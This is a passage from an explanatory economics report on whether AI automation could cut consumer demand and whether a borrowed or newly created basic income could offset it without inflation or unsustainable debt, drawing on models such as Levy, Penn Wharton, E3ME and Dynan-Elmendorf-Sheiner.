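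This is reasonable for one industry, but across a whole economy the money is income for chip designers, electricians, consultants and shareholders. If they spent half of it on the firms' products, as workers do, they would replace 0.228 of the 0.245 in lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that adding more industries would make the problem bigger, because layoffs in one reduce sales in all the others. That is true of lost wages, but a model with more industries would also have to count the suppliers' income.

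The model is therefore much better evidence that competing firms can ignore the harm they do to each other than that a whole economy will run short of customers. The paper does not claim to diagnose "an active crisis". It suggests looking for industries where mass layoffs coincide with falling profits, since cheaper production would normally raise profits. But it says that displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale.

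### Will the money be spent or invested?

Most economists who replied to Citrini started by tracing where the money goes. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht (2026) dismisses "Ghost GDP" because every dollar of output is income for someone. If workers receive less of it, owners receive more, and what they do not spend can finance investment such as data centres. He also argues that the scenario leaves out falling prices, which would slow the downturn. When AI makes services cheaper, people can buy more.

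The trading firm Citadel Securities made a similar case, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The firm argued that the scenario could happen only if labour income collapsed and owners spent none of their income. It also expects mass automation to raise the price of computing power until people are cheaper for some tasks.

In *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen answers "No." He argues that falling prices make people's savings worth more and that AI would give them exciting new things to buy.

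These replies refute Ghost GDP but do not rule out a slump. Output equals income in a recession too, because firms stop making what they cannot sell. Falling prices also do little to help people with debts, since a laid-off worker with a mortgage owes the same number of dollars however far prices fall.

The economist Brad DeLong, whom Barro quotes, says the memo never explains why productivity gains "that boost most people's real incomes" would make consumption collapse. The objection is fair if most people's incomes rise, but the scenario assumes they fall.

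In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated, a period now called Engels' pause. This suggests that growth can survive weak wages for a long time. Lichtenberg reports that the analyst Paul Kedrosky raised this comparison during the debate over the memo. Engels' pause is a good reason to worry about workers' share of the gains, but it doesn't illustrate a collapse in spending well because output kept growing.

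Investment is already supporting demand in the United States, though perhaps not reliably. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that spending on AI was strong while other parts of the economy were weak. He thinks high share prices have done more than AI construction to keep people spending, and he calls AI-driven spending fragile.

### How small a shift could cause a slump?

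*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, by Imas, gives an example in which nothing replaces the lost consumption. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Households also have some baseline spending that does not depend on their income. AI cuts labour's share of income from 60% to 5%, while lower prices raise baseline spending by only about 5%, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls by almost 48%, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

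In a version of the model with investment, firms would have to invest more than half of all output to prevent a slump, compared with 15% before. If they could not find enough worthwhile projects, output would fall by 63%.

Imas thinks output is unlikely to shrink, partly because labour's share of income would have to fall a long way first. But with his own numbers and no investment, output starts to fall once labour's share drops below 57%. Output would hold up at a labour share of 5% only if baseline spending doubled. He argues more convincingly that people keep finding new things to want, that new products would attract investment, and that governments would probably act before the economy shrank.

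In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) simulate the same small fall in the labour share, from 60% to 57%, but include investment and interest rates. In their simulation, automation raises potential output by 10%. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) fixed, actual output falls by 7% and workers' income by about 12%, because firms expect weak sales and do not invest enough to make up for the lost consumption.

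If the central bank instead adjusts interest rates to keep everyone employed, the same automation produces a boom in this model rather than a slump. Output eventually rises by 10%, and workers' consumption drops at first but ends up higher than it was at the start. Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* similarly argues that AI probably won't crash the economy and that "we know how to deal with it" if it does.

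Fornaro and Wolf see two limits to what central banks can do. The first is inflation. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise faster than pay. Kevin Warsh, then President Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, argued instead that AI's productivity gains would let the Fed cut rates without causing inflation, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, this becomes more plausible later, once firms have built enough new capital for productivity to catch up. US prices are rising by 3.7% a year, so the early inflation is the more pressing problem.

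The second limit comes after the investment boom, when consumption may be so weak that full employment requires an interest rate below zero. If the central bank cannot cut that far, it cannot restore full employment by itself, and the shortage of demand can last. How soon this happens depends heavily on the initial interest rate. Fornaro and Wolf start this simulation with a real rate of only about 0.5%, which leaves very little room for cuts.

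To help with both limits, they propose employment subsidies, paid for by a tax on owners of capital. A subsidy supports workers' spending and makes them cheaper to employ, which holds prices down. A deficit-funded UBI would also support spending, but it would not lower the cost of labour. It would therefore suit the later shortage of demand much better than the inflationary early years, when many of the layoffs would happen.

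## Would a basic income paid for by borrowing create jobs or raise prices?

In 2017 and 2018, two American research groups each simulated a policy in which the government borrows to pay every adult $500 a month. One group projected that the economy would be 6.5% larger after eight years than without the payments, and the other projected that it would be 6.1% smaller after about ten. Neither simulation included AI. But the groups disagreed mainly about how much spare capacity the economy has and how much people work when they receive extra money, and AI could change both.

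### Why borrowing could make the economy grow

Nikiforos, Steinbaum and Zezza (2017) reached the optimistic result in *Modeling the Macroeconomic Effects of a Universal Basic Income*, a report for the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute. They used the Levy Institute's stock-flow-consistent model of the US economy, which counts every payment as someone's receipt and every debt as someone's asset. In this model, output depends on how much people want to buy. Households spend 70 cents of each extra dollar, firms hire to meet the demand, and the new employees spend more in turn.

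They tested three payments, phased in over four years: $250 a month for each child under 16, $500 a month for each adult, and $1,000 a month for each adult. The largest would cost about $3 trillion a year. The table compares the economy after eight years with one that has no UBI. Several of the figures come from *The Macroeconomic Effects of a UBI* (Chrisp, 2023), a review of nine models.

| Monthly payment | Output, borrowed, all households alike | Output, borrowed, poor spend more | Output, tax-funded, poor spend more | Unemployment rate, borrowed | Prices, borrowed |
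|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 per child | +0.79% | +0.84% | +0.27% | −0.12 points | +0.26% |
| $500 per adult | +6.5% | +6.79% | +1.65% | −1.12 points | +2.02% |
| $1,000 per adult | +12.56% | +13.1% | +2.62% | −2.11 points | +3.77% |

In the version of the model where all households have the same spending habits, a tax-funded UBI has almost no effect, because the tax reduces spending by about as much as the payment increases it. The other version assumes that the poorest fifth of households spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and the richest 1% spend 30 cents, so moving a dollar from the richest to the poorest adds 60 cents of spending. But funding the $1,000 plan through taxes would more than double households' federal taxes.

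Borrowing adds to spending without taking money out through taxes, so a basic income funded this way has a much larger effect on jobs than a tax-funded one. Under the $1,000 plan funded by borrowing, the labour force grows by about 4.7 million people and unemployment falls. In a labour force of about 165 million, the two changes together add roughly 8 million jobs, or one for about every $370,000 of annual payments. That makes a basic income an expensive way to create jobs, though it has other purposes.

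The payments raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. They also increase the annual deficit by 9.1% of GDP, even after counting the extra tax revenue from a larger economy.

These results require an economy with a lot of room to grow. The Levy model has no limit on what firms can produce, and Nikiforos and colleagues assume that people do not work less when they receive a UBI or pay higher taxes. According to a commentary from the Niskanen Center, another think tank, the results also require that large permanent deficits leave interest rates unchanged and that the Federal Reserve allow the boom to continue. Its writer is sympathetic to basic income but compares the result to the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves.

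As evidence of slack, the Roosevelt report points out that US output in 2016 was 14% below what official forecasters had expected ten years earlier. The borrowed $1,000 plan would use up almost all of that gap. But the forecast may have been too high, in which case much of the apparent slack never existed. There is even less reason to assume so much slack now. A 2.1-point fall from the November 2026 unemployment rate of 4.0% would leave it at 1.9%, and employers would probably start bidding up wages well before it fell that far.

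### Why the same plan could shrink the economy

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested the $500 plan in *Options for Universal Basic Income Dynamic Modeling* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2018). Kent Smetters, who directs the model, said, "we found just the opposite effect", according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication.

Their overlapping-generations model follows people of different ages as wages, interest rates and behaviour adjust to one another. In the model, people plan ahead and work less when they have a guaranteed income. The economy also starts close to capacity, so there are few idle workers and machines for extra spending to put to use.

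Borrowing also harms the economy by crowding out private investment. The government sells about $1.5 trillion of bonds a year to pay for the UBI. Savers who buy them have less to lend to firms, so interest rates rise and firms invest less. Over time, workers have fewer machines and buildings to work with, so each hour of work produces less.

The researchers also modeled the plan with funding from an extra payroll tax of 11.25% and, separately, from money from abroad that nobody has to repay. *The Effect on Households of Different Methods of Financing a UBI* explains the differences. Capital services, in the last column, are what machines and buildings contribute to production.

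| How the $500 plan is funded | Output, 2027 | Output, 2032 | Hours worked, 2032 | Capital services, 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | −6.1% | −9.3% | −6.7% | −18% |
| Payroll tax | −1.7% | −1.7% | −3.2% | −1.3% |
| Outside money | −3.4% | −3.7% | −5.9% | −3.9% |

In the outside-money case, there is no government borrowing to crowd out investment, so output falls mainly because people work less. By 2032, reduced work accounts for about 3.7 percentage points of the 9.3% loss in output under borrowing, and crowding out explains most of the remaining 5.6 points. In 2027, reduced work accounts for the larger share, because lost investment takes years to add up.

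Changes in output don't reliably show whether households are better off. When outside money funds the basic income, households work less and consume more, so the average household is better off even though the economy shrinks. With borrowing, total consumption falls and the average household is worse off. Hourly wages would probably fall too, because the figures imply that output per hour is about 0.5% lower in 2027 and 2.8% lower in 2032. If labour kept the same share of income, wages would fall by a similar amount.

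Federal debt would be 63.5% higher in 2027 than without the plan, and 81.1% higher in 2032, according to *Income Support*, the Penn Wharton Budget Model's summary. A smaller economy also generates less tax revenue, so Social Security would collect 10.4% less by 2032.

The assumption about work is open to challenge. Sahm, Nuñez and Balakrishnan (2021), in *Model Behavior*, report that the Penn Wharton team took the largest estimate from a study of Alaska, which pays every resident a yearly share of its oil wealth. But the study found no effect on overall employment and only a modest rise in part-time work. Smetters accepts that choosing a model's default settings involves "a subjective decision", though he says the choice draws on academic research.

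### Which assumptions would AI make true?

If AI displaces workers, output would depend much less on people's willingness to work. If more people want jobs than firms will hire, someone who quits because of a UBI makes room for somebody else, and output hardly changes. If wages instead fall until everyone has work, quitting reduces output only by about what the person was being paid, which would be little once AI has driven wages down. Either way, much of the damage in the outside-money case would disappear.

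The effect on investment depends on timing. While companies are building data centres, chip factories and power stations, they compete with the government for the same savings, so a large UBI funded by borrowing could delay the investment that is supposed to make the economy richer. The crowding out in Penn Wharton's model is therefore a serious concern during an AI investment boom, and it would do more harm if AI made investment unusually productive.

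The Levy model's assumptions become more realistic after the boom. In the later stage of Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, described in the previous section, consumption is so weak that full employment would require a negative interest rate. Firms lack customers rather than finance, so government borrowing need not displace investment and could encourage it by raising sales.

However, even with the right amount of slack, the economy might not add the 8 million jobs projected by the Levy model. The model's links between spending, output and employment are based on historical data, mostly from a time when firms needed more staff to serve more customers. Firms that use AI may be able to serve more customers without hiring.

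### What other models find

Sahm and colleagues, writing for the Jain Family Institute, a research organisation, compared six models by scaling each to a programme costing 0.5% of GDP, the size of the 2021 expansion of the US child tax credit. In two models, output rose by 0.3% to 0.4%, and in the other four it fell by 0.2% to 0.4%. For a payment of $1,000 a month to every adult, the predictions range from a 15% fall in output to a 15% rise.

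One of the two positive results comes from the Levy model. The other comes from replacing means-tested benefits, which people lose as they earn or save more, with a UBI that they keep. This change encourages work and saving, but it also takes money from some of the poorest households. The second result does not support adding a UBI funded by borrowing to the existing system.

Much of the disagreement between models comes from different assumptions about how much people change their working hours when their hourly take-home pay changes. Suppose a tax cuts a worker's take-home pay from $25 an hour to $22.50. At one extreme, the models assume the worker still works 40 hours a week, and at the other, that the worker cuts back to 36. This assumption matters less for a deficit-funded UBI, which doesn't raise tax rates while the borrowing lasts, but how people respond to the extra income still matters.

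Only three of the nine models in Chrisp's review test borrowing. The third is a model of Scotland from the Fraser of Allander Institute. When the institute's researchers modelled only the extra spending from a UBI that Scots did not fund through taxes, output rose by 1% at first and 3.5% in the long run. Prices rose by 1.4% at first but later returned to the level expected without the UBI. When the researchers added tax rises and people's decisions to work less, output fell by 2.5% in the long run. Because the funding also changed, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from people working less.

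Daruich and Fernández's model in *Universal Basic Income*, one of the six in the Jain comparison, includes a test for automation. They study how a tax-funded UBI affects work, saving and education, and in their main case output falls by 13%. The damage is smaller when they raise the risk of lasting job loss, as automation might, but later generations still lose out because parents invest less in the skills of children who can count on a UBI. This argument would weaken if AI greatly reduced what those skills could earn. Sahm and colleagues add that, in this model, a temporary payment could help even though a permanent one does harm.

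### A test with widespread automation

*Macroeconomic implications of a basic income* (Kőműves, Thoung and Zagdanski, 2022) gives automation a much larger role. It uses E3ME, a model from the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics, to simulate the loss of 15% of British jobs to machines by 2035. The losses range from about 8% in public and personal services to 28% in transport.

Investment in the machines raises output at first. Then that investment slows, laid-off workers cut their spending, and output falls below its normal path. The researchers next added a UBI, funded with newly created central-bank money and large enough to replace the income households as a whole had lost. It reaches £2,231 per person per year in 2035, at a total cost of £178 billion.

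| UK in 2035, compared with no automation and no UBI | Output | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 5.4% lower | More than 18% lower |
| Automation with UBI | 0.4% lower | 14% lower |

The UBI recovers more than nine tenths of the lost output but only about a quarter of the lost jobs. Even the jobs estimate may be too high, because the model assumes that people with a UBI work slightly shorter hours and that firms hire others to fill the gap. An employer with capable AI might automate those hours instead.

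The equal payment also does little for people who lose their jobs, as in the example of a hundred adults. It would replace about 7% of a lost £30,000 salary.

The UBI has almost no effect on prices in these simulations. Automation lowers prices by cutting firms' costs, and the added spending does little to push them back up. But the low inflation figure is unsurprising given the assumptions behind it. The researchers acknowledge that demand has a weak effect on inflation in E3ME, and that firms can usually expand to meet demand. They also assume that lower unemployment will raise wages less than it did in the past.

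The result for jobs is more persuasive. Most of the lost jobs do not return even though the model's assumptions favour the UBI, with plenty of spare capacity and no interest or taxes to pay. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they doubled the amount of automation and raised the UBI to match.

### How large a payment could spare capacity absorb?

Sawyer (2024), in *Macroeconomic Observations on Paying for and Funding Universal Basic Income*, explains why borrowing has a limit. Leaving out foreign trade, a government's deficit always equals private saving minus private investment. When the government borrows to pay people, incomes, saving and tax revenue can rise until the economy reaches full capacity. An economy already at full employment has no spare capacity for a UBI unless the government raises taxes or cuts other spending.

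The earlier example of a hundred adults with a total income of $6 million shows roughly how much room a UBI would need. Suppose people spend 70 cents of each extra dollar after tax, as in the Levy model, while taxes take 25 cents of each extra dollar of output and investment stays the same. Let *X* be the extra output that the economy could produce and *U* the total UBI that would bring it to full capacity. The new spending must equal the new output:

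$$X = 0.7\,(0.75X + U)$$

Rearranging gives *U* ≈ 0.68*X*. Shared among a hundred adults, the largest payment that would not overheat the economy is:

| Extra output the economy could produce | Largest borrowed UBI per adult |
|---|---|
| 0% | $0 |
| 5% | $2,040 a year |
| 10% | $4,070 a year |
| 20% | $8,140 a year |
| 29.5% | $12,000 a year |

In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, automation eventually raises potential output by 10%. Even if all of that extra capacity were unused, it would support only about a third of a $12,000 UBI. This assumes people spend 70 cents of each extra dollar. If they spent 50 cents, the same capacity would support a $7,500 UBI.

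The room for borrowing also changes from year to year. Private investment can collapse one year and boom the next, but people need a basic income to be reliable. A payment that is the right size in a slump would be too large once firms started investing again, unless the government was ready to raise taxes. Sawyer therefore thinks governments should design a UBI together with the taxes to pay for it, and set the deficit separately according to the state of the economy.

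### Would AI produce enough to prevent inflation?

Elon Musk argues that AI will produce so much that this limit will disappear. He repeated the claim in June 2026 when he proposed direct payments from the US Treasury (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*). In a video clip, he called the policy "basically just issuing money to people" and predicted falling prices (*Elon Musk Predicts Universal High Income And Deflation*).

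His reasoning is sound but incomplete. If people keep the same share of their income as money, prices rise when the money supply grows faster than output and fall when it grows more slowly. His conclusion therefore depends on how fast each grows, and he gives no figures for either.

Bourne estimates that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year. The US money supply, mostly bank deposits, was about $22 trillion at the end of 2025. If the government created all the money for the payments and took none back through taxes or bond sales, the money supply would grow by roughly 17% in the first year. Annual growth would slow to about 10% by the fifth year because the payments would stay the same while the money supply increased.

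To keep prices stable, output would have to grow just as fast. It does in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, where the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. But the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect growth of only 3.5% a year around 2050, even with rapid AI progress. At that rate, prices would rise by about 13% in the first year of payments. The "high income" that Musk promises would be more than $1,000 a month, so it would require even faster growth.

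Prices could also rise because the Treasury can send payments within weeks, while firms take years to build power stations and reorganise around AI. *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks*, in International Business Times Australia, reports some economists' concern that energy demand, supply bottlenecks and transition costs could raise prices in the near term. The AI industry would compete with households for some of the same electricity and building workers.

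Some things will remain scarce however capable AI becomes. In *WHAT WOULD HENRY GEORGE SAY?*, the Henry George School of Social Science points out that Musk's argument does not work for land, because nobody can make more of it. Robots might build houses cheaply, but they cannot add building plots in the centre of San Francisco. If everyone has more to spend on living there, rents will rise.

The average cost of living can stay stable while it rises for some households. Suppose rents rise by 10% and AI cuts all other prices by 5%. The cost of living would barely change for a household that spends 35% of its budget on rent, but it would rise by 2.5% for one that spends half.

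*What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* calls Musk's inflation forecast possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking". That criticism seems fair for the next few years. If AI does produce growth of close to 20% a year, general inflation will be much less of a worry, though rents in desirable places could still be a problem.

### What happened to prices when governments and charities sent cash?

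The closest thing to an experiment on prices took place in rural Kenya. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied 653 villages. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in villages the researchers chose at random. The researchers also varied how many nearby villages received money, so they could measure effects on people and businesses that received none.

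The payments equaled more than 15% of a year's local output. Each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50, and households that received no money also spent more. Yet prices rose by only about 0.1% on average, apparently because local businesses had spare capacity, such as shopkeepers waiting for customers, and could sell more at little extra cost.

This is strong evidence that a large cash payment need not cause inflation where the economy has spare capacity, but much weaker evidence for a deficit-funded UBI in a rich country. Donors abroad provided the money, so nobody in Kenya had to lend it or pay it back. It was a one-off payment, and villagers could buy goods from the rest of the country without affecting national prices. The extra spending also went largely to businesses that relied on people. In an economy full of AI, businesses with spare capacity might not need people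 to meet the extra demand.

The pandemic payments in the United States were closer in scale to a national UBI. Most adults received up to $1,200 in the spring of 2020, $600 the following winter and $1,400 from March 2021. Consumer prices rose by only 1.4% during 2020, although the money supply grew by about a quarter. Prices rose by 7% during 2021, and annual inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022.

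Jordà, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?*, compared the US with other rich countries that spent less on supporting incomes. They estimated that the extra US support may have added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. That estimate covers higher unemployment benefits as well as the cheques. Bernanke and Blanchard (2023), in *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, attributed most of the early rise in inflation to energy and food prices and shortages of particular goods.

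Both explanations can be true, because shortages raise prices more when people have money to spend. Many households saved their early payments, which delayed the effect on prices, so low inflation in the first year was a poor guide to inflation in the second.

The pandemic reduced supply by closing factories and keeping people at home, whereas AI should increase it by letting firms produce more. Once AI has raised output, a UBI the size of the pandemic cheques should therefore cause less inflation than they did. But the cheques came to at most $3,200 per adult over about a year, and then they stopped. A UBI of $1,000 a month would pay almost four times as much every year.

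Evidence from longer-running schemes is limited. Chrisp notes that Iran had very high inflation after it replaced fuel and other subsidies with cash for all households, but international sanctions hit the economy at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### What changes if the central bank creates the money?

Some advocates want the central bank to pay for a UBI with new money so the government doesn't have to borrow. Sawyer points out that this is more like ordinary borrowing than it seems. Whenever a government spends, it draws on its account at the central bank, which puts new money into people's bank accounts. The government then takes money out again through taxes and bond sales. It would fund a UBI with new money by leaving out the bond sales.

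Whether the government sells bonds or the central bank creates the money, recipients get the same payment, so the first effect on spending is much the same. The limit on how much the economy can produce is also much the same. When the economy is at full capacity, bond sales raise interest rates and firms invest less. If the central bank instead creates the money and keeps interest rates low, prices rise and everyone's wages and savings buy less.

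Funding a UBI with new money does not necessarily save the state interest either. When people deposit their UBI, their banks gain reserves, which are deposits at the central bank, and many central banks pay interest on these. A central bank could stop paying it, but Sawyer questions whether people would willingly hold ever more money that earned nothing and lost value with inflation. If they spent it on goods instead, they would push prices up further.

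Using the E3ME model, Kőműves and colleagues find that by 2035 government debt as a share of GDP would be 40 percentage points lower with automation and a UBI than with automation alone. This is partly because the UBI revives the economy and raises tax revenue. But they also assume that new central-bank money creates no liability, so the debt figure excludes the cost of the UBI itself. If the central bank paid interest on the extra reserves, the state would still face an interest bill that grew with each year of UBI payments.

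Central banks already create money through quantitative easing, in which they buy bonds from investors. They can later withdraw that money by selling the bonds. A central bank that created money to pay for a UBI would get no bonds in return to sell later. To control inflation, it would have to raise interest rates, which usually means paying banks more on the reserves it has created, or rely on the government to raise taxes.

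In a long slump with interest rates near zero, these differences would be small, because the state would pay almost no interest on either bonds or reserves. Creating money would appeal most to a government that could no longer borrow cheaply. But if lenders were demanding high rates because inflation was already rising, creating money would also be most dangerous then.

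## Could growth from AI carry the debt?

A government that borrows to pay for a basic income relies on a larger economy to carry the debt later. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider paying every American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a person living alone. They estimate that this would cost more than $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

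The table compares that cost with the budget for the year to September 2026, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Lawder's *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (2026) reports that year's deficit as 6.2% of GDP, which implies GDP of about $32 trillion.

| United States, fiscal 2026 | Trillions of dollars | Share of GDP |
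|---|---|---|
| Federal revenue | 5.40 | 17% |
| Federal spending | 7.40 | 23% |
| Deficit | 1.99 | 6.2% |
| UBI of $15,000 per person | About 5.1 | 16% |

Borrowing the whole amount would raise the deficit to about $7 trillion, or 22% of GDP.

The net cost would be lower if the UBI replaced existing benefits. Social Security, the public pension system, cost nearly $1.7 trillion (Harring, 2026, *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2 trillion for fiscal 2026*). Abolishing it would cut the net cost to about $3.4 trillion, still more than a tenth of GDP. But a retiree on the average benefit would lose over a third of it, because the UBI would pay only $15,000. A review by Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, cited by Dynan and colleagues, found that a UBI would send a much larger share of the money to working-age people without children or disabilities than existing programmes do. Much of the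 saving would therefore come from people who rely on those programmes now.

A UBI costing 5% of GDP is more plausible to fund by borrowing. It would cost $1.6 trillion a year and pay each person about $4,700, or a little under $400 a month.

### How borrowing adds up

Economists usually measure public debt as a share of GDP, because a larger economy can pay more interest. Next year's debt ratio depends on this year's in a simple way:

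$$d_{t+1} = d_t\,\frac{1+r}{1+g} + p$$

Here *d* is debt divided by GDP, *r* is the average interest rate on the debt and *g* is the growth rate of the economy. The last term, *p*, is the primary deficit (government spending excluding interest, minus revenue) divided by GDP. Both *r* and *g* must include inflation, or both must exclude it.

Suppose debt and GDP are both $100 and the government borrows only to pay interest. If the interest rate (*r*) and the growth rate (*g*) are both 4%, debt and GDP both rise to $104 and the ratio of debt to GDP stays at 100%. If *r* is 5% and *g* is still 4%, debt rises to $105 and the ratio to about 101%.

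The table adds a UBI of 5% of GDP a year, funded by borrowing for 20 years. It also tracks an existing debt of 101% of GDP, roughly what the United States has today, and assumes that the rest of the budget balances before interest.

| Interest rate compared with growth | Existing debt after 20 years | Debt added by the UBI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point lower | 83% of GDP | 91% | 174% |
| Equal | 101% | 100% | 201% |
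| One point higher | 123% | 110% | 233% |

Over 20 years, the size of the payment affects the added debt more than the gap between *r* and *g* does. Even if *g* exceeds *r* by one percentage point, the UBI adds 91 percentage points to the debt-to-GDP ratio. The gap matters less because interest has little time to build up on the later payments, but its effect grows over longer periods.

A permanent deficit-funded UBI would raise debt as a share of GDP even if the economy's growth rate exceeded the interest rate. If the UBI added 5% of GDP to the debt each year and the interest rate stayed one percentage point below the growth rate, the added debt would level off at about 500% of GDP. At that level, the one-point gap would reduce the debt ratio by 5% of GDP a year, which would offset the new borrowing. With a three-point gap, the added debt would level off at about 167% of GDP. Lenders might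 well demand higher interest long before the debt reached 500%.

The gap currently favours the US government. It paid $1.36 trillion in interest on about $40 trillion of debt, an average rate of roughly 3.5%. (The $40 trillion includes money that parts of the government owe each other, which the 101% figure excludes.) GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter of 2026, before adjusting for inflation, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

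One strong quarter is a poor guide to the next 20 years, though. The Treasury issued much of the debt when interest rates were lower, and it has to replace those bonds as they mature. Harring reports that yields on 10-year and 30-year Treasury bonds reached 24-year highs in October. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, expects the average interest rate to exceed growth by 2031, according to a budget update from Brookings, a think tank. The CBO also expects primary deficits to average 2.1% of GDP over ten years, so a UBI would bring *p* to about 7%.

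The example leaves out the UBI's effect on growth. The debt ratio would be higher under the Penn Wharton model, in which borrowing shrinks the economy, and lower under the Levy model, though the growth in the Levy model would not be enough to pay for the scheme. If output rose by 6.5%, as in that model's $500 plan, a government that collects 17% of GDP in taxes would gain only about 1.1% of GDP a year in revenue.

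### Four scenarios for US debt

US debt is projected to rise steeply even without a UBI. In *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*, a summary by CRFB, which campaigns for smaller deficits, debt reaches 108% of GDP in 2030, 129% in 2040 and 175% in 2056. Interest would then take up 37% of federal revenue, up from 19% now, according to the House Budget Committee (2026).

Dynan and colleagues ask how AI might change that path if Congress kept its current policies. They vary the growth rate of total factor productivity, which is output from a given amount of labour and capital. CBO expects it to grow by 1.1% a year in private business outside farming, which makes up about three quarters of the economy.

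| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Effect on jobs | Who receives the extra income | Extra GDP after 30 years | Change in debt ratio | Debt ratio in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to current income | 16% | −39 points | 136% |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | 16% | −49 points | 126% |
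| 3. Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | Unemployment 1 point higher, participation 1 point lower | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | 16% | −49 points | 126% |
| 4. Permanent job losses | 1 point | Unemployment 2 points higher, participation 4 points lower | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 35% | −49 points | 126% |

AI improves the debt ratio in every scenario, but the ratio still ends up well above today's 101%. The scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts, and Dynan and colleagues don't assign them probabilities.

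In the first scenario, 30 points of the 39-point improvement come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices rather than wages, and CBO's methods let spending on defence, education and transport fall as a share of GDP. Another 7 points come from the combined effect of a larger economy and higher interest rates on the existing debt, and only 2 come from higher tax revenue as a share of GDP.

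Dynan and colleagues doubt that this would last. Apart from the largest benefit programmes, federal spending has stayed roughly stable relative to GDP for decades, because politicians have kept adjusting it. If retirees and public services shared fully in the growth, as few as 9 of the 39 points might remain. In Hargreaves Lansdown's *Analysis-AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*, Kent Smetters of the Penn Wharton model likewise expects faster growth to do little to curb Social Security spending, because new retirees' benefits rise with average wages.

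The improvement is larger in the second scenario because the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6% for all households. Greater inequality therefore improves the budget, as long as the government doesn't act to reduce that inequality.

The third scenario has the same effect on debt because of its assumptions. It assumes that AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any given time, but that those who keep their jobs make up for the lost labour by working more hours or becoming more skilled. The estimate also leaves out extra benefit payments to people who lose their jobs. If output fell with employment, debt would improve by less.

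### Why twice the growth does not help more

The fourth scenario is the closest to the case for a UBI. By the end, about 6% of workers, or around 10 million people, have lost their jobs permanently. GDP is 35% higher than it would have been without the extra growth, but the debt ratio improves no more than in the second and third scenarios, which have half the extra productivity growth.

This is because all the extra income goes to owners of capital, whom the government taxes more lightly than workers. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) compares the top federal income tax rate on wages, 37%, with the 21% companies pay on their profits.

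Dynan and colleagues estimate the tax on AI's extra income in several steps. They first take new investments that earn just enough to cover the cost of financing them. Deductions for investment reduce the tax on these to about 10%. Existing assets and unusually high profits face a higher rate. A company pays 21% of such profits in corporate tax, and its shareholders then pay an effective 9% of what is left:

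$$1-(1-0.21)(1-0.09)\approx 28\%$$

They assume half of the extra income falls into each group, which gives an average of 19%. They lower this to 15% to allow for tax evasion.

If workers in the richest fifth shared the gains with owners, the government would collect 25.9% of the extra income. Debt would then be about 81% of GDP, which is 94 points below CBO's projection and lower than today. The 45-point difference in debt between collecting 15% and 25.9% is plausible, because the extra income makes up about 26% of GDP after 30 years. Collecting the lower share would cost the government about 2.8% of GDP in that year alone.

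The 49-point figure is sensitive to the assumed tax rate. Without the allowance for evasion, a rough interpolation between the two cases gives an improvement of about 65 points. But debt would improve by less if weak consumer demand caused a lasting slump, a risk that Dynan and colleagues mention but do not model.

### How much UBI would the growth pay for?

A 49-point improvement over 30 years is worth about 1.6% of GDP a year before interest, about a third of the cost of the smaller UBI. Borrowing 5% of GDP for 30 years would add 150 points of debt if *r* equalled *g*. The debt-to-GDP ratio would then reach about 276% in 2056, even with the improvement from AI.

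This calculation is rough because the benefits of faster growth build up gradually. If they rose steadily from zero, they would be worth about 3.3% of GDP in the last year, still less than the UBI would cost. In the early years they would be worth almost nothing, but the government would already be sending payments.

At today's prices and GDP, 1.6% of GDP would pay each person about $1,500 a year. That would use up the whole improvement and leave debt on course for 175% of GDP. The more favourable version of the fourth scenario, with a 94-point improvement, would pay for about $2,900 per person a year.

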